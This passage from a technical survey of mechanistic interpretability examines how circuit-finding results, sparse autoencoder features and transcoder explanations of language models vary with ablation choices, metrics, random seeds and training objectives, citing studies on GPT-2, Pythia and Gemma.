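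Training can also provide a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to fill in words replaced by a mask token. Through this training, the mask came to represent a missing word. Ordinary language models have no such token, and the paper argues that they can only extrapolate when given a zero vector or a padding token, because they have never seen either in training. To explain an output of Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues apply integrated gradients to each input token, with the mask's embedding as the baseline.

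Starting the path at the mask embedding is better than starting at an arbitrary vector, but only the two ends of the path occur in training. A vector halfway between the mask and "Paris" is neither a mask nor a word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made up of states from training. Replacing the token directly with the mask and measuring the change in the logit would avoid this problem.

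The mask also represents an unknown word rather than the absence of a word, and the model has learned to infer unknown words from their context. If the surrounding text makes a word obvious, masking it may change little, even if the model relies on that word when it is visible. In this respect, masking resembles the Shapley method that replaces unknown inputs with values that fit the known ones, which gave x₂ half the credit for a function that never used it. The mask is also a baseline only for input tokens, so a researcher who wants to ablate one of Steerling-8B's attention heads still has to choose what to replace its output with.

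## One circuit-finding task under many defensible settings

Besides the baseline, a researcher looking for a circuit chooses what counts as a part, how to score the result, how small the circuit should be and which sentences to use. These settings are competing ways to make precise the question of which parts of the model carry out a behavior. The model stays the same throughout, but the settings are not mathematically equivalent. Two settings can give different circuits without either being wrong, so the important question is how much the circuits differ.

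### Finding and scoring a circuit

Researchers have most often compared settings on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The sentences come from 15 templates with interchangeable names. A corrupted sentence uses three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so it has no repeated name and no right answer.

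A circuit search treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each component that writes to the residual stream to each later component that reads from it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. ACDC, a popular search method, starts at the output and works backwards, removing each edge whose ablation hardly changes the result. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all the edges at once from gradients. Its variant EAP-IG averages the gradients over several points between the corrupted and the original input. With either version, the researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

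The usual faithfulness score on this task is the share of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit keeps:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit for "Mary" − its logit for "John") / (the same difference in the full model)

If the full model puts "Mary" 3 logits above "John" and the circuit alone puts it 2.4 above, the score is 80%. A score above 100% means that the circuit puts "Mary" further above "John" than the full model does.

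### One circuit, many scores

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much such a score depends on the test, covering more variations than earlier comparisons had. They left the circuit alone and changed one detail of the measurement at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
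|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with those from one corrupted sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name John before Mary, as above | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

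The last change, averaging before or after taking percentages, can also alter the score. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong names is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another for the full model, and 3 and 2 for the circuit. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. If the full model's difference is close to zero on some sentence, the percentage can become very large. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still fail to match it on many individual sentences.

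Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so a test of it should ablate edges at those positions. That test gave a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues call this result concerning because this test best represents the original hypothesis.

Other choices change the task. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one edge carried only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. It doesn't belong if ablation instead replaces the edge's value with its value on another input, because positions are the same in every input. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. For IOI, Miller and colleagues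 suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that behavior is taken as given.

The gap between tests is just as large in a newer model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that scored a perfect 1.00 when tested by patching but 0.35 when it had to produce the behavior alone.

### Running 15,840 searches

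A changed score might not matter if researchers still explained the model the same way. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether the explanation changes by running the circuit search itself under many settings and translating each circuit into a short statement. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, took the settings only from published implementations, and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

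Each specification combined seven choices: the search objective (the quantity used to score edges), the ablation method, the corrupted sentences, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt format, and the random seed that selects the sentences. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left six. Two of the seven ablation methods don't use corrupted sentences and the other five can use any of four kinds, which makes 22 combinations. With four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt formats and five seeds, the total is 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

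A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about where in the model the behavior happens and how widely it is spread. The claims came out as follows:

| Layers named | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The two most common claims therefore place the same behavior at opposite ends of the network. To summarize the disagreement, Mahale uses a flip rate, the probability that two different specifications drawn at random give different claims:

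F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c. If six analysts say "early" and four say "late", F is 1 − (6·5 + 4·3)/(10·9), or about 53%. For the 7,561 specifications, F was 73.2%. With nine possible claims, its maximum is about 89%.

No single choice accounts for most of this. The flip rate stays high even if all analysts agree on one of the seven settings:

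| Setting that everyone shares | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted sentences | 70.9% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Different choices determine a circuit's structure and the claim made about it. The metric affects the claim most but has little effect on structure, which Mahale measured by circuit size. Mahale attributed only 0.7% of the variance in size to the metric, and 78.8% to particular combinations of ablation method and corrupted sentences. Mahale concludes that standardizing the ablation method would fix almost none of the problem. That is right for the ablation method alone, but standardizing it together with the corrupted sentences might help more than you would expect from either row of the table, because most of the variance comes from their combination.

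### How much of the disagreement is about size

The 7,561 circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000, nearly a third of the model's edges. Of these, 2,492 are the smallest size and 2,067 are the largest. The largest circuits all lead to the same claim, "early layers, distributed", and make up two thirds of all circuits that support it, while the sparse circuits mostly point to late layers. Mahale calls the two claims contradictory, and as statements in a report they are. But a small circuit with only the strongest edges could lie entirely inside a large one. Two analysts who reported them would then disagree only about how many edges to include, not about the model.

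Differences in size also explain much of why the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its edges. This overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If a 10-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is 0.1%. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger contained the smaller. The low median is therefore poor evidence that circuits of similar size disagree.

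The comparison with random circuits shows the same effect. Overall, the flip rate was 73.2% for circuits from the searches and 67.7% for random sets of edges of the same sizes. But a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP layer and so always gives the same claim, which makes random circuits look stable. Among pairs of equal size, the searches have the lower flip rate, 27.5% against 42.3% for random sets, so they do find something about the model.

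Mahale's strictest test compares only circuits of equal size and also drops size from the claim, leaving just "early", "middle" or "late". Claims still differ in 27.1% of pairs (95% confidence interval 25.5% to 28.6%). This is the best single number in the study because nesting can't explain it. It also averages over two very different groups. Claims from circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges never differ. For each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the range in which a reader might learn something specific from a circuit, claims that include the size class differ in 34% to 58% of pairs.

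All these numbers come from one model and one task, and the planned replication on a second model, Pythia-160M, has not yet been run. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications. It kept nearly all of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, but only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplies over half of the surviving circuits, though it is only one of four metrics. The flip rate also weights every surviving specification equally, whereas real analysts would probably cluster around a few popular ones.

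### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this on a copying task, where a model that has seen "A B C D" and later "A B C" should predict "D". Running ACDC on five Pythia models with common, rare and intermediate tokens produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different edges, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different edges, so different edges alone don't show that the model handles rare tokens with a separate mechanism.

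Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another, and the tests did distinguish the two mechanisms. They also found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The choice between nodes and edges also mattered for the IOI circuit, but there the edge-level test had given the higher score.

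Mahale argues that the IOI circuits are not interchangeable in this way, because two circuits agreed on which sentences they got right only about as often as chance would predict. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the circuits were interchangeable, the flip rate would mostly measure which of several equally good circuits a search returned.

This answer is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of sentences, close to what guessing between two names would give, and circuits that guess would agree only as often as chance predicts. A third of the circuits have only ten edges, so they may disagree because they hardly perform the task, not because they use different mechanisms. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so they could differ only in their rare mistakes. These mistakes mostly fell on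 different sentences, which is some evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but their main computation could still be the same.

### A test for evidence filed with regulators

Mahale is interested in filed statements because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to submit technical documentation, including the system's "general logic". A circuit-based account could describe that logic, but it would be of little use if a second competent analyst would have filed an incompatible one.

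The proposed standard is simple. The provider lists the defensible settings, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider then runs the search under all the settings and finds π*, the share that give the most common statement. The evidence is acceptable at a tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

The study considers tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and even the loosest would require at least 80% of the specifications to agree. For IOI, π* is 41.1%. Even the vaguest version, which allows only two statements about which part of the input mattered, reaches 72.9%. The provider would also have to report the flip rate and how many specifications each setting discarded.

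This rule spares a regulator from deciding which ablation method is correct. But it measures agreement, not accuracy, so a program that always printed "several layers contribute" would pass with 100%. The provider also draws up the list of settings and could leave out any that would lower agreement. A regulator would need some say over both the list and how detailed the explanations must be, which brings back part of the judgment the rule was meant to avoid.

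### Variation from the data

Circuits can change even when every setting stays fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of sentences, like the result of an opinion poll. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of ablating each edge on one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

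Averaging reduces the effect of variation between single inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a cutoff then turns the averages into a circuit, and even a small error can move an edge across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues redrew each dataset 100 times at random, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each version. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. When they reworded the prompts instead, the average overlap was 0.80.

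Changing the method had larger effects. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of seven configurations produced a nine-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the six-edge median circuit, an overlap of 0.07. But all seven circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the inputs, so they are better evidence that the searches failed than that several good explanations exist. The results for Greater-Than, a task about completing a year, are more informative. Six of the seven circuits differed from the model on only about 20% of inputs, yet their overlaps with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

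Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks have shown that non-identifiability can occur. Using more sentences or better estimates could remove some of the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets.

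Some of the variation comes from details that seem too minor to report. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC produced substantially different IOI circuits when only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer changed. One response is to run many searches and keep the edges that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each edge by how often it appears across a set of configurations, and separates a stable core from edges that depend on the settings. The score still depends on which configurations the researcher includes.

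### Results that survive a change of ablation

Some findings about IOI are less fragile. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the backup heads that take over when the three main Name Movers are removed. Removing those three only reduces GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The method ablates each remaining head with the Name Movers present and again without them, then ranks the heads by how much their effect on the output grows.

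The team tested the ranking against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than random:

| Replacement for a head's output | Ordinary single-head ablation | Growth after removing the Name Movers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.974 |
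| Output from another input | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The new ranking does well under all four replacements, probably in part because the task is narrower. The researcher supplies the Name Movers, ranks only whole heads, and doesn't apply a threshold to turn the ranking into a circuit. Both measurements also use the same replacement, so some of its side effects may cancel. Still, similar scores don't show that the same heads are at the top of all four rankings. With zero ablation, only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight.

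*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides a broader check, covering six tasks, including IOI, and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The study removed each task's circuit of heads and MLP layers using zero ablation, then repeated the test with mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the main conclusions held. This is good evidence that the choice between zero and mean ablation need not matter when testing what happens without a circuit. It doesn't contradict the results of Miller and colleagues, who ablated everything except the circuit, which disturbs far more of the model.

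In the rerun, the researchers also kept the circuits fixed and changed only the method of removing them. When they replaced EAP-IG with a circuit-finding method based on relevance propagation, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

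## Learned features and replacement layers that fit equally well

Attention heads, neurons and the connections between them are part of a model's architecture. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a second, sparser model on the first one's activations and analyze its parts instead. These learned parts are only approximate substitutes. Two sets can fit the original model about equally well but suggest different explanations of how it works, and one of those explanations can be wrong.

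### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which McCann used to compare copies of Pythia, rebuild an activation vector x in two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is a function, such as ReLU, that sets most of the activities to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the full list of directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes

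‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. ReLU SAEs usually penalize the sum of the feature activations, while TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

Accurate reconstruction and sparsity need not select a single dictionary. Suppose the activations are mixtures of (2, 1) and (1, 2) in varying positive amounts. A dictionary with those two directions reconstructs every mixture exactly using two active features, but so does a dictionary with (1, 0) and (0, 1). The training loss of a TopK SAE with k = 2 is therefore the same for both. A penalty on the sum of the feature activities would favor the first dictionary. If all directions have length 1, reconstructing (2, 1) takes a total activity of 2.24 with the first dictionary and 3 with the second.

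A dictionary can also score better on the training objective for reasons unrelated to the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one per color and one per shape, needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one per combination, needs only one, so it has a lower sparsity penalty, even though the network's later layers may use color and shape separately.

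An SAE trained on activations at one point gets no information about those later layers, so two models with the same activations there would get the same dictionary, even if one used only the colors and the other only the combinations. Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model never uses. For example, if a model only adds two inputs x and y, and y equals x² throughout the data, an SAE could learn features for different stretches of the parabola. So the features that describe the activations well may not be the ones the model computes with.

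### Stretching the activations before training

Which of two dictionaries has the smaller reconstruction error can depend on how the activations are scaled. For example, if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, a dictionary A that reconstructs the first entry perfectly and ignores the second has an average squared error of 1. A dictionary B that reconstructs the second entry perfectly and captures 90% of the variance of the first has an error of 10. If both entries are rescaled to a variance of 1, A's error is still 1 but B's falls to 0.1. Rotating the activations preserves squared error, as it does cosine similarity, but stretching them can change both. Any invertible stretch of the values in an attention head gives an exact rewriting of the model, so the model's function doesn't determine which scaling to use when measuring the error.

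Whitening is a systematic way to equalize the scales. It subtracts the average activation, rotates the vectors onto uncorrelated axes and divides each axis by its standard deviation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without this step. They measured sparsity in the whitened coordinates, but undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so that the error kept its usual meaning. These are the averages:

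| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Detecting a known concept | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one concept without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

With whitening, the SAEs fit the activations slightly worse but detected concepts better. The improvement in concept detection was clear only for ReLU SAEs; the differences for TopK SAEs were within the noise. Some of the ReLU gain may come from a change in sparsity, because the same penalty weight can produce a different number of active features in whitened coordinates.

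The TopK comparison avoids that problem because k is the same in both versions. A TopK SAE can absorb the whitening into its weights if its directions can have any length. Both versions can then express the same reconstructions, so the better concept detection probably comes from training reaching a different solution. Whatever the cause, a researcher who chose the dictionary with the lowest error would have chosen the one that was worse at detecting concepts.

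### Features that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an SAE's dictionary depends on its random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

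Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds but with the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

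Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the first SAE would have had a clear, accurate description of a feature that another run didn't produce.

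Dictionary size matters too. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B by "stitching", which adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added feature duplicates it. The larger SAEs had features of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

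Some of the overlapping features resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" would resemble "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained meta-SAEs, which take the feature directions of one SAE as data and learn a sparse decomposition of them. A feature for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Leask and colleagues take this as evidence that features in large SAEs can be divided further. The directions can be, but this doesn't show that the model processes Einstein as a sum of these parts. A meta-SAE has its own sparsity objective and no more information about later layers than an ordinary SAE.

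### Unstable features in a stable subspace

When a feature from one SAE does not reappear in another, the second SAE may lack the feature or may describe the same region of activation space with different directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

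The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 62 active | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK, 64 active | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK, 80 active | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU, 93 active | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. The ReLU SAE's stability fits the earlier example, where a penalty on total activity broke a tie that TopK did not break. More training improves stability only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

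Unstable features matter less individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling, capitals or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable features.

As a group, though, the unstable features were reproducible. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A synthetic test shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional data from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs agreed much better on the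 plane than on the directions within it.

They don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The real subspace is much less specific than a plane. By their measure, it has about 460 dimensions, 60% of the residual stream's 768, which leaves a lot of room for different features.

Stability is still a useful check. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, yet automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. But a stable feature isn't necessarily one the model uses, because the sparsity term can favor a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features with every seed.

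### An attempt at identifiable features

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, try to make the result of training unique. Let D and D′ be the dictionaries from two training runs on unlimited data, and f and f′ the functions that compute the activities. Their definition of success requires small errors ε_D and ε_z such that

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

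for almost every x, where Π only reorders features and flips their signs. The definition asks two runs to agree with each other. It doesn't ask them to agree with the model's true features, which nobody can check on a real model.

The second condition is necessary because two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different features. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (2, 1) equals both 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) and 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). Both sums are exact and use two features. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, given any encoder, another encoder can meet the same error limit with different active features.

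They make three changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative activities, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second penalizes overlap between the directions of features likely to be active together. The third computes the activities in several steps instead of one. They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if their reconstruction error is low, the directions of features likely to be active together overlap little, and the data contain enough different combinations of features.

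To test this, they measured the agreement between two runs as the Jaccard overlap of their active features:

| SAE | Agreement, synthetic data | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative activities | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With multistep encoding too | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

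On the synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly reproducible, but on the language model it is slightly less reproducible than plain TopK, despite having the lowest error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimization. Another possible reason is that they built the synthetic data from exactly 4,096 fixed directions, the same as the number of features in the SAE. Pythia's activations may not have that structure.

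### A layer that remembers what the original computes

An SAE describes activations, while a transcoder replaces a computation. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a sparse set of features, which makes it much easier to trace how features in one layer affect features in the next. But a transcoder can predict the output by a different method from the layer's own. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry:

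yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder found these same ReLU features. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which responds to p and outputs p. The ordinary features for the first three entries also shifted so that they stayed silent on p. The original layer has no special treatment of p at all. The transcoder learned one because a single memorizing feature is sparser than three ordinary ones, and the saving counted every time p came up.

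A simplified version with only the first three entries, all nonnegative, shows what can go wrong. The memorizing feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which adds its value to all three outputs. The ordinary feature for x₁ is ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), and those for x₂ and x₃ have the same form.

| Input | Original output | Transcoder output | Active transcoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
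| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 2 |

If inputs like the last one are rare in the data, the average error stays small. Someone using the transcoder to explain the output on p would say that the layer recognizes a familiar input and recalls the answer, but the layer handles each entry separately.

Olah's remedy compares how the two layers respond to small changes. At p, increasing x₁ slightly changes only y₁ in the original, but in the transcoder it also increases y₂ and y₃, because all three depend on the memorizing feature. The Jacobian J is the table of all such responses, and the remedy adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

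‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation, so Olah estimates the penalty from the responses to random directions. Another advantage of the Jacobian is that, for a ReLU layer, it doesn't change when the neurons are reordered or their input and output weights are rescaled. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, but some ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate.

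Olah points out two limits of matching Jacobians. First, a transcoder can artificially improve its match by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the original model's Jacobian will contain small responses that are side effects of this sharing. A good explanation should leave them out.

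### Two steps turned into one

Each ordinary transcoder has to match the output of its own layer, which limits how far its computation can differ from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because a feature that reads the input of one layer can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The cross-layer transcoder is meant to represent a feature once when several layers build it up together, but it can also skip a step in the model's computation.

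Take a model with two MLP layers that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

so e + f is 1 if a and b differ, and g + h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

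The same answer is available in one step, by checking for each of the four input combinations that make the expression true:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

A cross-layer transcoder trained on the 16 possible inputs learned a shortcut of this kind. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only features in the first layer, and no feature in the second layer was ever active. A circuit drawn from it would show the inputs producing the answer directly and would leave out e, f, g and h.

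The sparsity penalty encourages a single feature to write to several layers, because having an active feature write to another layer adds less to the penalty than activating a separate feature. Under a common form of the penalty, one feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41, while two separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 2.

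A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model did use e, f, g and h in its second layer, even though it could have used a, b, c and d from the residual stream instead.

The one-step formula above gives exactly the same answer as the original for all inputs between −1 and 1, not just the 16 in the data. One could object that a shortcut matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, so the experiment should have included some, but new inputs from this range would not reveal a difference. The two can differ outside it. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0. An intervention separates them without unusual inputs. When a and c are true and b and d are false, setting e to zero changes the original's answer from 1 to 0, but the formula still gives 1 because it never uses e.

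A one-layer circuit is a wrong account of a model whose second layer depends on the first, even though one layer is enough to compute the expression.

### Two accounts of a memorized license

The two kinds of transcoder also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B reaches its top prediction. On a few dozen prompts, all layers contributed to the per-layer transcoders' circuits, and the cumulative contribution grew roughly evenly with depth. In the cross-layer transcoder's circuits, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers.

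The per-layer and cross-layer circuits gave conflicting accounts of one prompt. The MIT software license contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer circuit combined features that promote forms of "sell" with features that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests that general grammar accounts for much of the prediction and that memorization adds a correction. The cross-layer circuit mostly connected early features for particular tokens directly to "sell", which looks like pure recall.

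The verb features do affect the model. Pushing against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and they had a similar effect on an invented license that Gemma couldn't have memorized. No counterpart turned up in the cross-layer circuit.

This favors the per-layer account but isn't conclusive. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that the model computes that direction as a separate step on the way to "sell". The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training could account for some of the contrast. Or the cross-layer transcoder could have just missed a feature in this one case. The obvious fix is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3, this hardly changed how active features were spread over the layers.

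### Dividing the weights instead

Another response is to stop replacing the model's layers and divide up its own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a method called VPD that writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece measures the incoming vector's component along v_c and writes that amount along u_c. The pieces and the remainder always add up to the model's original weights, so running the model with all of them gives the original output.

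Requiring the parts to add up to the original weights rules out very little by itself, since the weight 6 in 6·ReLU(x) can also be written as 6 + 94 − 94. Ablation provides a stronger constraint. A separate network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. Training then multiplies each piece by some number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's output. A piece with g = 0 must therefore be harmless whether it is on, off or partly on, in any combination with the others. It must also always be possible to switch off the remainder.

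In the example, removing both 94 and −94 does not change the weight, but removing only one changes it to −88 or 100. Both pieces therefore count as important, and a further penalty on the number of important pieces favors a division without them. Many circuit searches test only whether everything outside the circuit can be removed at once, so they would not detect the problem.

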